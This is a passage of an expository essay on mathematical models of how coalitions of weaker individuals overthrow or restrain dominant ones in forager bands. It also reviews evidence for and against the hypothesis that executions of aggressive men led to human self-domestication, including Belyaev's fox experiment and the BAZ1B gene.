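People who choose to live as equals must also be able to enforce that choice. Chimpanzees resent their alphas and form coalitions against them, but another alpha usually takes over. Researchers have built mathematical models of how many weak individuals it takes to beat a strong one, when they will take the risk, and whether they will stay united after they win.

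### A model of fights and friendships

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated a group whose members constantly fight over status, food or mates. Each member has a fighting ability, chosen at random between 0 and 10. Each also has an affinity toward every other member, a number that is positive for liking and negative for dislike. All affinities start at zero. Every fight then goes through the same steps:

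1. Two members start a fight, and each of the others notices it with a probability of 0.5.
2. A member who notices considers one of the two fighters, picked at random, and may help him. If he doesn't, he considers the other.
3. The model compares the strength of the two sides and picks a winner. A side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides.
4. Affinities change. Members of the winning side like one another more, by 1 point, and losers like one another more, by half a point. Opponents like one another less, by half a point.

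Between fights, all affinities drift back toward zero, as people gradually forget old favors and grudges.

The chance of helping in step 2 depends on affinity. If a bystander's affinity toward a fighter is x, Gavrilets and colleagues set the chance that he helps at

h = 1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) × e^(−ηx))

Here β is the chance that a bystander helps a fighter toward whom he feels neutral, and η controls how quickly that chance rises with affinity. In the standard runs, β is 0.05 and η is 0.5, so a bystander helps 5 percent of the time at an affinity of 0, about 51 percent at 6, about 89 percent at 10, and about 2 percent at −2.

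Friendships in this model begin by chance, when two members happen to help the same fighter and win. They then become slightly more likely to help each other, which makes further shared victories more likely unless they forget the first one before the next fight. Members don't work out whether a fight is worth joining or which side will win, which the researchers thought would be too hard for apes and early humans when many individuals were involved.

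### How many weak fighters equal one strong one

In step 3, a coalition's strength is the average ability of its members multiplied by the square of their number. Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia derived this square law for battles around the time of the First World War. The number is squared because having more fighters helps in both attack and defense. If two men attack one, they land twice as many blows as a single attacker would, and their opponent has to divide his blows between them.

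The reasoning assumes that all the attackers can reach their opponent at once. If he stands in a narrow doorway and they have to come at him one at a time, a side's strength is only the sum of its members' abilities.

Suppose a man of ability 10 fights alone against peers of ability 2. His strength is 10. Three peers have a strength of 2 × 3² = 18, so their chance of winning is 18/28, or 0.64.

| Number of peers | Strength under the square law | Chance of winning | Strength if abilities add | Chance of winning |
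|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.50 |

If he has ability S and each peer has ability s, n peers match his strength when s × n² = S, so the break-even number of peers is the square root of S/s. Here that is the square root of 5, or about 2.24, so two peers are likely to lose and three are likely to win. If abilities merely add, the break-even number is S/s, and it takes five peers to have an even chance.

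The difference grows with the gap in ability. Matching someone 100 times as strong as each of his peers takes 10 peers under the square law and 100 if abilities add. No man is 25 times as good a fighter as his neighbors, so under the square law the other five men in a camp of six could always expect to beat the strongest if they all fought him together.

The weaker men may not all unite against the strongest. Suppose a camp has seven men, one of ability 10 and six of ability 2. If all six oppose the strongest man, they win with a probability of 0.88. If one of them joins him instead, his side has an average ability of 6 and a strength of 24, and the remaining five have a 0.68 chance of winning. If two join him, the other four have a chance of only 0.43. Each defector weakens the coalition and strengthens the bully's side, so a bully with two supporters out of six is more likely than not to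 stay in charge. Boehm wanted nearly everyone in the coalition because a divided band would suffer too much damage, but under the square law it may also lose.

A leader's supporters can also turn on him. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on modern dictators, whose problems include palace coups and the breakup of the coalitions that keep them in power. The risk of betrayal helps explain why dictators often appoint loyal people to jobs that require competence.

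The model calculates only the odds of winning and leaves out injury and death. Even favorable odds may not persuade a particular person to take part, since people other than the target can die in a successful attack, as happened in the ambush of /Twi.

### Weapons, information and food

Gavrilets and colleagues warn that the square law may stop applying when individuals can control the weapons, information or food that decide who wins. They speculate that this happened as the first states formed. Such control would make some individuals far stronger than others and make coalition size matter much less.

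The second effect is more damaging. Suppose control of the weapons raises a man's ability from 10 to 1,000, while everyone else stays at 2. Under the square law, 23 people could still expect to beat him. A forager camp has fewer men than that, but a village could gather enough. If abilities only add, beating him would take more than 500 people.

Weapons, information and food probably undermine the square law in different ways. A ruler behind a wall can fight his attackers a few at a time. A ruler with informers can arrest the members of a plot separately, before they act together. A ruler who owns the food can buy supporters and let opponents go hungry. In each case the opponents may still be stronger in total but can't use their strength all at once. Whether opponents can do so is also the test for any other powerful actor, including an AI company.

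### From scattered friendships to one alliance

Gavrilets and colleagues ran their model with groups of 10 to 30 members. They counted two members as allies if each was at least 1.5 times as likely to help the other as to help someone they were neutral toward. This threshold is low enough that two members can meet it for a while after a single shared victory, so the researchers also measured how tightly the members of an alliance were connected and how often they helped.

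Strong alliances appeared suddenly. As the researchers gradually increased the size of the group, the chance of noticing a fight or the readiness to help, or slowed forgetting, little changed until they reached a threshold. Past it, the group went from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported one another. The researchers compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

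The threshold could help explain the early loss of hierarchy in Knauft's U-shaped curve. If our ancestors slowly became better at remembering favors, following others' quarrels and recruiting help, their politics could have changed quickly after a long period of little change. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation requires apes and humans to lie on opposite sides of the threshold, which nobody has established.

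Strong alliances alone do not make a group equal. Members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting ability, but one alliance can do far better than another, or than people who belong to none, so the group can still be a hierarchy with a clique at the top.

A single alliance could include everyone only if friendships passed from one generation to the next. The researchers added births and deaths to the model and let newcomers inherit a parent's affinities or copy those of a role model. When newcomers inherited little, a few separate alliances persisted, similar to those biologists have observed among chimpanzees in Uganda and bottlenose dolphins. When newcomers inherited nearly everything, a large alliance won more fights, so its members had more children, who also joined it. Within several generations, the whole group could belong to one alliance, with little difference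 in success between strong and weak members.

Some of this equality is built into the model, which assumes that the members of a winning side share each prize equally or have an equal chance of getting it. In real life, the strongest member might take more than his share. The model also leaves out most of Boehm's theory. Individuals in the model help their friends, but nobody objects to dominance or singles out an upstart. The alliance makes people more equal without anyone intending it, so it would not count as a reverse dominance hierarchy under Boehm's definition. But it could have given early humans a reliable group of supporters before they had an egalitarian ethos.

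*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* objects that affinities in the 2008 model by Gavrilets and colleagues have no explicit connection to language, which many researchers think was important in making humans egalitarian. In its own model, gossip turns private resentment into coalitions against dominant individuals. This model also shifts suddenly to equality, so the result does not depend entirely on how the 2008 model represented friendship.

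### When the last outsider joins

An alliance that includes everyone can be unstable. In some runs, one alliance gradually absorbed the whole group, then quickly broke up because its members fought each other. It had been fairly stable while at least one person remained outside.

A fight with an outsider unites the alliance, because the members who join in are all on the same side and normally win. After the last outsider joins the alliance, every fight is between allies, and those who take opposite sides like each other less afterward. Gavrilets and colleagues calculated that, in a group of 20, the average affinity within the alliance settles at 15.00 if everyone belongs to it, but at 23.75 if there is one outsider.

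They also proposed a condition for an alliance of everyone to last:

2αNω²/μ > 10 × (var δ/δ̄² + 1 − ω²)

N is the size of the group, α is how often each member gets into a fight, ω is the chance of noticing a fight, and μ is the rate of forgetting. δ̄ and var δ are the mean and variance of the four changes in affinity after a fight. For a group of 20 with the standard settings, the left side is 200 and the right side is 277.5, so the alliance should break up. If members forget half as fast, the left side rises to 400 and the alliance should last. This matches the two runs that the researchers describe in detail. The group went through cycles of unity and collapse with standard forgetting and stayed egalitarian with slower forgetting.

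If human alliances work at all like this, a band might hold together better when it has someone to unite against. When the Ju/'hoansi laughed at a big shot, or the Inuit killed an old woman for sorcery, the act may have strengthened ties among the others, whatever the target had done. This is only an analogy, since the outsiders in the model are simply people without allies.

### Who takes the risk

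Real people consider the danger before joining a fight, even when they like one of the fighters. This creates the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone in camp benefits when a bully is sanctioned, including those who stayed in their huts, so each person would rather leave the effort and risk to others.

The square law makes the problem worse once a coalition has a few members. Suppose six men of ability 2 would benefit equally from defeating a bully of ability 10, whether or not they fight. A fourth fighter raises the chance of victory from 0.64 to 0.76, but a fifth raises it only to 0.83. If each man weighs the risk of fighting at a tenth of what he would gain from certain victory, the fourth will join but the fifth will not. Yet the fifth man's help would raise the chance of victory by seven percentage points for all six men, a combined benefit about four times as large as the risk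 to him.

If the risk is great enough, nobody fights. The second recruit helps the most, raising the chance of winning from 0.17 to 0.44. If each man puts his risk at more than about 28 percent of the benefit, even the second man won't fight, and neither will the first.

The band might solve this problem by punishing people who don't help, but Wiessner never saw the Ju/'hoansi do so. Researchers have proposed several other solutions.

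Easily made weapons could lower the risk, as Woodburn thought poisoned arrows did among the Hadza. They reduce the advantage of strength, and a man can use them alone, so he has less need to recruit allies. Paul Bingham argued in *Human Uniqueness* (1999) that the ability to kill from a distance let a coalition enforce its rules at little risk to its members. People throwing stones or spears can all attack at once, as the square law requires. With five attackers instead of one, the target must divide his attacks among them and the fight should last about a fifth as long, so each attacker faces about one twenty-fifth of the danger.

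Weapons can also help the bully, as the attacks on Gau and /Twi suggest. They seem to make bullying riskier mainly when attackers can surprise the bully.

Another answer is coordination, which Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modeled in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010). In their model, members first signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish someone, and then act only if enough others have signaled too. The punishers' total losses shrink as more people take part. A willing punisher with too few partners suffers only the small loss from signaling, so willingness to punish can spread even if it starts out rare. Earlier models had trouble explaining this because they assumed that people punished regardless of what others did, which meant the first few punishers lost a lot.

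Foragers' private gossip about a bully works much like this signaling, as did the secret agreements made before Inuit executions. But Boyd, Gintis and Bowles were explaining how groups punish people who shirk joint work, and a shirker is less likely than a violent man to hear about the agreement and attack first. Someone may also signal that he will help and then hang back.

A third proposal is that helping a victim benefits the helper. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, Gavrilets (2012) modeled a group in which stronger members take resources from weaker ones and so have more offspring. He found that, under fairly general conditions, everyone except the bully gains if someone stops the theft, because evolutionary success depends on how many offspring one has compared with others. A tendency to defend victims can therefore evolve if coalitions are effective against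 bullies.

A theft can harm a bystander who loses no food. In a simple example, three men have two units of food each, and the number of children each has is proportional to the square of his food. Each then has a third of the children in the next generation. If one man takes a unit from another, the three have 3, 1 and 2 units, and their shares of the children become 9/14, 1/14 and 4/14. The bystander's share falls from 33 to 29 percent because extra food adds the most children for the man who already has the most food. If children were proportional to food, the bystander's share would stay at a third.

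A bystander loses less in a larger group. With ten men, the same theft reduces each bystander's share by about 5 percent of its value, compared with 14 percent in the group of three. Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013) quotes Gavrilets as saying, "The helping benefits are direct but delayed." Helping can therefore be selfish in evolutionary terms even if the helper feels only sympathy for the victim.

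This gives each bystander a reason to want the bully stopped, but he would gain just as much if someone else stopped the bully. So it reduces the free-rider problem but doesn't remove it unless the benefit to a single helper is larger than his risk. The three proposals work best together. If people lose something when others are bullied, can find out who agrees with them, and have weapons that let them strike by surprise, they need much less courage than the first man to challenge a bully openly.

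### What stops the winners from turning on one another

A coalition that can get rid of the strongest man can also get rid of others. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2006; revised version published 2008) models this danger. Each player has some amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else and divide the spoils. Its members can then do the same to one another, because nobody can make a binding promise to stop. A coalition is stable only if no part of it is both powerful enough to eliminate the rest and stable itself.

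Suppose that the players are almost equal in power, but never exactly equal. The stable sizes follow one by one:

- **One player** is stable, since there is nobody left to eliminate.
- **Two players** are not. One has slightly more than half of the power and eliminates the other.
- **Three players** are stable. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of those two would then be the next to go, so he refuses.
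- **Four players** are not stable, because three of them can eliminate the fourth and then feel safe.
- **Five players** are not stable for the same reason. Three have a majority and can eliminate two.
- **Six players** are not stable either. If they split into two groups of three, one group has slightly more than half of the power and can eliminate the other.
- **Seven players** are stable. It takes at least four to eliminate anyone, and groups of four, five or six would go on to purge themselves. Groups of three would be safe afterward, but they don't have a majority.

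The next stable size is 15, because a stable group of seven can take over any group of 8 to 14. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), a more recent paper on voting rules, reaches a similar result in a different way. It examines which rules a group would keep if it used those same rules to decide whether to replace them. Under one set of assumptions about how voters judge a change, the rules that last include a dictatorship and an oligarchy of three who decide by majority.

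The fear of later purges can protect a strong man as well as a weak one. Suppose a man has power 2.9 and his four peers each have about 1. Removing him takes more than half of the total power, so all four peers must join. But once he is gone, three of them can eliminate the fourth. The one who expects to be left out therefore refuses to join, and the strong man stays. A majority may thus tolerate someone it could defeat, because its members don't trust one another.

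In other cases the weaker players eliminate the strongest. If the members of a ruling coalition divide the spoils in proportion to their power, each prefers weak partners. So in a group of four near-equals, the weakest three will eliminate the strongest.

Forager bands don't come in sizes of three, seven and fifteen, and the executions that Boehm and Lee describe don't lead to one purge after another. The theory may not fit these bands partly because it treats the spoils as fixed, so that fewer survivors means more for each. In a band, a man who helps kill a good hunter also loses the meat that hunter would have shared. People who expect a purge can also move to another camp, whereas the players in the theory can't leave. Purges may also be less likely because, under the egalitarian ethos, people distinguish a man who has bullied others from one who is merely outnumbered. If everyone agrees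 on the difference, someone who helps remove a bully has less reason to fear that he is next.

These protections depend on people being free to leave and useful to one another. Coalition members are not useful to one another when they compete for a prize that only one of them can have.

### Group size

Larger numbers favor a coalition under the square law, and in the 2008 model larger groups formed alliances more easily. Yet large societies usually have more hierarchy than small ones. *Phase transition from egalitarian to hierarchical societies driven by competition between cognitive and social constraints* (Caticha, Calsaverini and Vicente, 2018) attributes this to the difficulty of keeping track of everyone's relationships.

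In their model, each person keeps a mental map of who is on what terms with whom. Each relationship he remembers takes one unit of mental effort. If he doesn't know how two people get along, he has to guess from the relationships he does know. For example, he may reason that an enemy's friend is probably an enemy. Longer chains of guesses lead to more mistakes. His total burden is the number of relationships he remembers plus α times the average length of the chain between two people. Here α stands for his mental capacity, and a person with more capacity can remember more relationships.

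The smallest map that still connects everyone is a star, in which he remembers only how each person gets along with one central figure. In a group of ten, a star has nine relationships and a complete map has 45. Each relationship added to the star takes one more unit of memory and shortens the chain between two people from two steps to one. The model averages chain length over all pairs, so the benefit of that shorter chain is α divided by the number of pairs. A complete map is therefore worthwhile only if α is greater than the number of pairs in the group.

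The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the group's size, from 105 in a group of 15 to 435 in a group of 30. A person with an α of 200 would keep a complete map of the smaller group but only a star for the larger one. In simulations of groups of 7 to 15, Caticha and colleagues found that the change was gradual, with an intermediate range in which somebody was usually at the center but not for long. They compare this range to societies with big men. When people gossiped enough, they came to agree on who was at the center.

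The researchers treat a complete map as egalitarian and a star as hierarchical, assuming that people who see one person as central will come to accept inequality. But a central person need not have power. Everyone in a camp may define their relationships through a popular grandmother who can't give anyone orders.

The two models disagree about group size mainly because the 2008 model assumes that each member notices half of all fights, whatever the group's size. That becomes less believable as a group grows, and more people make a coalition stronger only if they know what is happening to one another. Suppose forgetting is slower, so that a group of 20 has a lasting alliance. If the group doubles to 40 and each person notices only a quarter of the fights, the left side of the stability condition falls from 400 to 200 while the right side stays near 280, so the alliance should break up.

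Caticha and colleagues compared their theory with data on 248 cultures from the anthropologist George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*. Of the 91 cultures whose communities averaged fewer than 100 people, 59 had no class distinctions among free people. Of the 50 cultures with communities of more than 1,000 people or with sizable towns, only two had no such distinctions.

They also predicted that community size would matter more in harsh climates. On a scale from 0 (no classes) to 2 (a hereditary aristocracy or complex classes), cultures in harsh climates averaged 0.37 with small communities and 2.0 with large ones. In mild climates, the averages were 0.80 and 1.45. The pattern fits the prediction, but only three cultures, including the Inca, had both a harsh climate and large communities.

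The link between community size and class is much better supported than the effect of climate, but it doesn't show that limited memory causes hierarchy. Large communities usually farm, store food and own land, which can give leaders something to control. Free-riding also gets worse as groups grow, so people may accept a leader who will punish on their behalf. The simulated groups had at most 15 members, while the towns in the database were so much larger that even very clever people couldn't keep track of everyone's relationships.

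## Whether humans are a self-domesticated species

If coalitions killed aggressive men for thousands of generations, they may have changed human nature as well as the politics of the band. Boehm thought so, and so does Richard Wrangham, a Harvard anthropologist who has studied wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Their execution hypothesis holds that such killings made humans a self-domesticated species. It requires that *Homo sapiens* evolved to be less impulsively aggressive than its ancestors, which is uncertain even if the killings happened.

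### Two kinds of aggression

Reactive aggression is an impulsive, angry response to a threat or provocation, as when Igsivalitaq murdered a man in a fit of temper. Proactive aggression is a planned attack that serves a goal, as when some Inuit secretly agreed to kill a repeat murderer and chose one of his relatives to do it.

Wrangham (2017) argued in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* that humans have a strong tendency toward proactive aggression, like chimpanzees, but a weak tendency toward reactive aggression, more like bonobos. The execution hypothesis needs this distinction because executions are themselves violent. If aggression were a single trait, the executioners would presumably be about as aggressive as the men they killed, and it would be hard to see how the killings could make the species gentler.

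Physiological research gives some support to the distinction. *Androstadienone modulates human aggression in a sex-dependent manner* summarizes studies that link reactive aggression to the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, which are involved in emotion and its control. The studies link proactive aggression to other parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in pursuing rewards. Reactive aggression also goes with a stronger fight-or-flight response, whereas in men proactive aggression goes with unusually low arousal. Wrangham gave a slightly different account in a 2019 interview with the Harvard Gazette, saying that both types use the same parts of the brain but that the wiring between those parts differs.

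Breeding experiments are more relevant to evolution than brain studies are. Wrangham told the Gazette that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. If so, natural selection could also reduce one type of aggression without reducing the other.

Many attacks do not fit neatly into either category, an argument that *Maladaptive Aggression* attributes to Bushman and Anderson. A man who broods over an insult for a week and then ambushes the person who insulted him is angry but has also planned his attack. Many of the revenge killings that Lee recorded among the !Kung were probably like this. Such cases are compatible with the execution hypothesis, which requires only that people's tempers can evolve separately from their willingness to plan violence.

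### What self-domestication means

The German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach wrote in 1795 that humans were "far more domesticated" than other animals. Charles Darwin disagreed, because he took domestication to mean that people chose which animals would breed, and nobody had controlled human breeding for long. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) recounts the one exception Darwin mentioned. Frederick William I of Prussia recruited very tall men as grenadiers and had them marry tall women, and people said that many tall men grew up in the villages where the couples lived.

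In the early twentieth century, some writers claimed that only certain "races" were domesticated and used this to defend racist policies. The anthropologist Franz Boas was among those who answered that all living humans were domesticated. By 1962 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had dismissed the notion of human domestication as "too vague an idea to be scientifically useful."

Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, tries to make the idea of self-domestication precise by defining domestication as a reduction in a species' tendency toward reactive aggression. In self-domestication, no other species causes the reduction, and the animals become less aggressive mainly toward one another. A species can meet this definition without physical traits common in domesticated animals, such as floppy ears.

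This definition is clear but hard to apply to the past, because researchers can't measure an extinct ancestor's temper and have to infer it from bones and genes. They can do this only if a decline in reactive aggression reliably changes other traits too, and the main evidence that it does comes from domesticated animals.

### Belyaev's foxes

The domestication syndrome is a set of traits said to recur in domesticated mammals. Besides tameness, lists often include white patches, floppy ears, curly tails, shorter faces, smaller teeth, smaller brains and a longer breeding season. Darwin noticed many of these similarities. No domesticated species has all of the traits.

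In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to find out whether selection for tameness alone could produce the other traits common in domesticated animals. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. The researchers put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how fearfully or aggressively the fox reacted. According to *Human Social Evolution*, they bred only the tamest 10 percent or so of each generation. They also kept an unselected line and later bred a third line for aggression.

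*The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the researchers saw changes in the foxes that they had not selected for, including wagging tails, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. After 15 generations, the tame foxes had about half as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as wild ones, according to *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication*. The "wild" foxes may have been the unselected farm foxes, which Belyaev called "wild controls."

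Belyaev concluded that selection for tameness had caused all these changes. If he was right, a fossil species whose face and teeth became smaller probably also became less aggressive.

### The neural crest explanation

The link between a fox's tameness and a white patch on its forehead is not obvious. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed that the traits shared by domesticated mammals have a common source in the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo. These cells form along the developing spinal cord, then travel through the body and become pigment cells, much of the face, parts of the teeth, and the adrenaline-releasing core of the adrenal glands.

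Suppose that people breed the calmest animals in each generation. Some of these animals are calm because they have slightly fewer neural crest cells, or cells that travel more slowly, so their adrenal glands and the associated nerves develop less fully. They respond less strongly to threats. The same shortage also affects the other tissues that neural crest cells build, so the breeders change those tissues without intending to. Pigment cells may not reach the feet, the tip of the tail or the forehead, which lie at the ends of the cells' routes, so the fur there stays white. The jaws and teeth may also be smaller.

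Wrangham acknowledges that only the effect on pigment is well established. He considers the proposed effects on ears, faces, brains and tameness plausible but unproven. He also cites genetic studies of cats, dogs, horses, rabbits, camels and other animals that found changes in genes related to the neural crest.

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) replied in *The neural crest cell hypothesis* that such findings are weak evidence for a common cause. Neural crest cells contribute to so much of the body that selection for almost anything, such as coat color or horn size, could affect the relevant genes. Wilkins and colleagues answered that one could refute their hypothesis by showing, for example, that domesticated animals do not have significantly fewer neural crest cells than their wild relatives.

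### Where the foxes came from

Belyaev's foxes descended from farmed foxes, though people often describe them as wild animals that became tame in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton started the first fox farm in 1887. Earlier breeders had failed because most foxes would not mate in captivity and the females often ate their young. Dalton and Oulton succeeded by giving the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens.

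Farmers bred the foxes for their fur, but experts of the time noticed that docile animals had more young, so the farms probably favored tameness unintentionally. A 1922 photograph shows the fox dealer Leo Frank holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank sent 65 pairs to Russia to start a fur industry there. Genetic tests on 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment found that all had inherited their mitochondrial DNA, which passes down through mothers, from Canadian foxes.

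Several traits that made the experiment famous had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Lord and colleagues also compiled figures on how common the traits were in Russia.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already present on Canadian farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

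Floppy ears were extremely rare in both groups and only slightly more common in the tame foxes. White patches and curled tails were much more common in the tame line. Selection for tameness could have caused this even if some foxes had white patches before the experiment, because selection can make an existing trait more common. But the tame line was a single small population, so the traits could also have spread by chance, and counting more foxes from the same line would not rule this out.

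A better test would be to see whether the tamest foxes within the tame line were also the most likely to have white patches. Lord and colleagues found no data on this. Geneticists found that white spotting and tameness were not inherited together in rats bred for tameness, which counts against a shared genetic cause.

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that if the Canadian foxes already had the traits after decades on farms, this suggests that domestication does produce them. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) repeat her point in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, likewise argued that a small core of shared traits exists and that Lord and colleagues had defined the syndrome too narrowly. But Wright and colleagues agreed that there is little evidence that the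 same genes cause both tameness and the other traits. The execution hypothesis needs more than a list of shared traits, because inferring a calmer temper from a smaller face requires knowing that the two change together.

### Changes without selection for tameness

Gleeson and Wilson accept that the syndrome exists but think captivity changes animals' lives in several ways. Males no longer have to fight one another for mates, and females have fewer males to choose from. Food is plentiful and predators are absent. Captivity puts severe stress on mothers, so females that cope well with stress leave more young. Different species may come to look alike because they face the same new conditions, even if no single gene or group of cells links the changes.

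Their best example is an experiment that Helen King and Henry Donaldson began with wild gray rats in the early twentieth century. Only 6 of the 20 wild females bred in captivity, and nearly all the mothers neglected or killed their litters. The researchers kept the colony going partly by giving pups to tame albino foster mothers. Over 25 generations the rats became more fertile than wild ones and lost their fear of people, although King wrote that nobody had tried to tame them. Some had piebald or albino coats, and some had short tails with fewer vertebrae.

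Tameness may still have mattered in these rats, because the calmer females probably raised more young, so captivity itself would have favored a calm temperament. The foxes that Belyaev's group bred for aggression are harder to explain, because they also had traits of the domestication syndrome and their skulls differed little from those of the tame foxes. If selection for aggression can leave an animal with a domesticated skull, then skulls are not reliable evidence of temperament.

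Bonobos are better evidence for Wrangham because nobody has bred them. Male bonobos are much less aggressive than male chimpanzees, and bonobos also have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains. The two species separated between about 0.9 and 2.1 million years ago. Wrangham thinks bonobos have changed more since then because chimpanzees look more like gorillas, a more distant relative of both. Gleeson and Wilson could attribute the same differences to weaker competition among males, without any genetic link between temperament and face shape, and a single pair of species is not enough to show which explanation is right.

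### How often people fight

The most direct evidence for a calm human temperament is how rarely people fight. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reports that aggressive conflict is roughly 100 to 1,000 times less frequent within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

Such a large gap is probably not just a counting error, but temperament may not explain all of it. People also fight far less often than bonobos, which Wrangham considers self-domesticated. People can talk through a quarrel or move to another camp, and their neighbors may punish them for fighting. They also have weapons, which make a fight more dangerous for both sides. The count therefore reflects both how easily people become angry and how well they restrain themselves and one another.

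It also compares humans with the wrong species, as Wrangham himself points out. The self-domestication hypothesis concerns a decline from earlier kinds of *Homo*, who may already have fought much less than chimpanzees do. Neanderthals, who had more heavily built faces than modern humans, are the closest available substitute for those ancestors. Beier and colleagues compared head injuries in Neanderthal and modern human fossils and found them in about 5 percent of each. Injured Neanderthals tended to be younger when they were hurt and when they died. The comparison includes only 21 injured skulls, and injuries from fighting are difficult to distinguish from hunting accidents. Modern humans also have thinner skulls, so the same blow might do more damage. The result neither supports nor rules out a decline in fighting.

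### Smaller faces, teeth and brains

The case for a decline therefore depends heavily on bones. Archaeologists identify domesticated animals by four changes: lighter bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, less difference between males and females, and smaller braincases. The archaeologist Helen Leach found all four in *Homo sapiens*. The oldest fossils usually assigned to the species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans. Wrangham infers from this that selection against reactive aggression began more than 300,000 years ago.

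He also notes that faces later became narrower, and that living men with relatively narrow faces tend to be less reactively aggressive. But this link among living men doesn't show that a whole population became calmer as its faces narrowed, because the average face could have changed for some other reason.

Braincases began to shrink only much later. *One Health, Two Species* reports that human brain volume has declined by 10 to 15 percent over the past 30,000 years. Wrangham acknowledges that other researchers have challenged the decline's significance. Even if the figure is right, the decline began almost 300,000 years after the Jebel Irhoud people lived, so it is weak evidence about what happened to them. Human bodies also became lighter, and smaller bodies generally have smaller brains.

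Domestication may not even make brains smaller. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, found that many of the standard comparisons use the wrong wild animal. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Dogs of average size have about the same relative brain size as modern wolves. Belyaev's tame foxes didn't have smaller brains either, so a decline in human brain size would not match the experiment the hypothesis relies on.

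Faces may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to temper. An older theory held that earlier humans needed massive faces because they used their front teeth as tools. McCall (2025) doubts this in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, partly because studies of how the skull bears force do not support it. Neanderthals and early modern humans also made very similar tools for a long time, yet their faces differed greatly.

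McCall's more serious challenge to Wrangham concerns timing. Early modern skulls from sites such as Omo in Ethiopia and Qafzeh in Israel are much more heavily built than recent ones, and some of the reduction seems to have sped up late in the last ice age and after it. Wrangham agrees that the change accelerated and thinks selection against aggression continued to the present. McCall answers that any explanation of self-domestication must account for these late changes. He suspects that population density affected them by changing how much men competed for mates, so he is proposing a different cause of self-domestication rather than denying that it happened.

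Part of the recent change may be unrelated to aggression. Leach attributed human domestication to life in permanent settlements, which changed people's diet and physical activity. Her explanation fits villagers of the last several thousand years much better than the people of Jebel Irhoud, who lived long before villages existed. The face may therefore have shrunk for different reasons in early and recent times.

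### The BAZ1B gene

Genes could link temperament to facial shape more directly than bones can. Modern humans separated from the ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group, between 400,000 and 700,000 years ago. Neither group's bones show signs of the domestication syndrome. If modern humans domesticated themselves after the split, they should have genetic changes that the other two groups lack.

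Wrangham reports that Zanella and colleagues found such changes in 2019 when they studied BAZ1B, a gene that regulates other genes involved in forming and moving neural crest cells. Their tests indicated that lower BAZ1B activity made many of those genes less active. They inferred that neural crest cells form and travel more slowly in modern humans than they did in Neanderthals and Denisovans. Estimates of when selection acted on genes related to self-domestication range from about 300,000 to 500,000 years ago, which fits the date of the Jebel Irhoud fossils.

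The finding gives a plausible account of how a change in neural crest genes could have made modern human faces smaller, but it is much weaker evidence about temper. Neural crest cells build most of the face, so almost any evolutionary change in the face is likely to involve genes that affect them. Selection could have favored a smaller face for its own sake, or for a reason nobody has identified, and left the same genetic evidence. Johnsson and colleagues raised this objection about domesticated animals, and it applies equally to humans.

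*Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* notes that one consortium has published about 2,000 dog genomes and plans to reach 10,000, so researchers can look for signs of selection in dogs and check whether humans show similar ones. But a shared change in a gene that shapes the face would be weak evidence about anger. Researchers would need to show that the modern human version of the gene makes people slower to anger than the older version did, and they cannot do that by comparing people if practically everyone alive has the modern version.

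## Whether executions made humans less aggressive

Foragers have certainly executed very aggressive men in recent times. Even if *Homo sapiens* did become less reactively aggressive over the past 300,000 years, the execution hypothesis also requires that foragers' distant ancestors killed enough such men, early enough in life, to change the next generation.

### From Darwin to Wrangham

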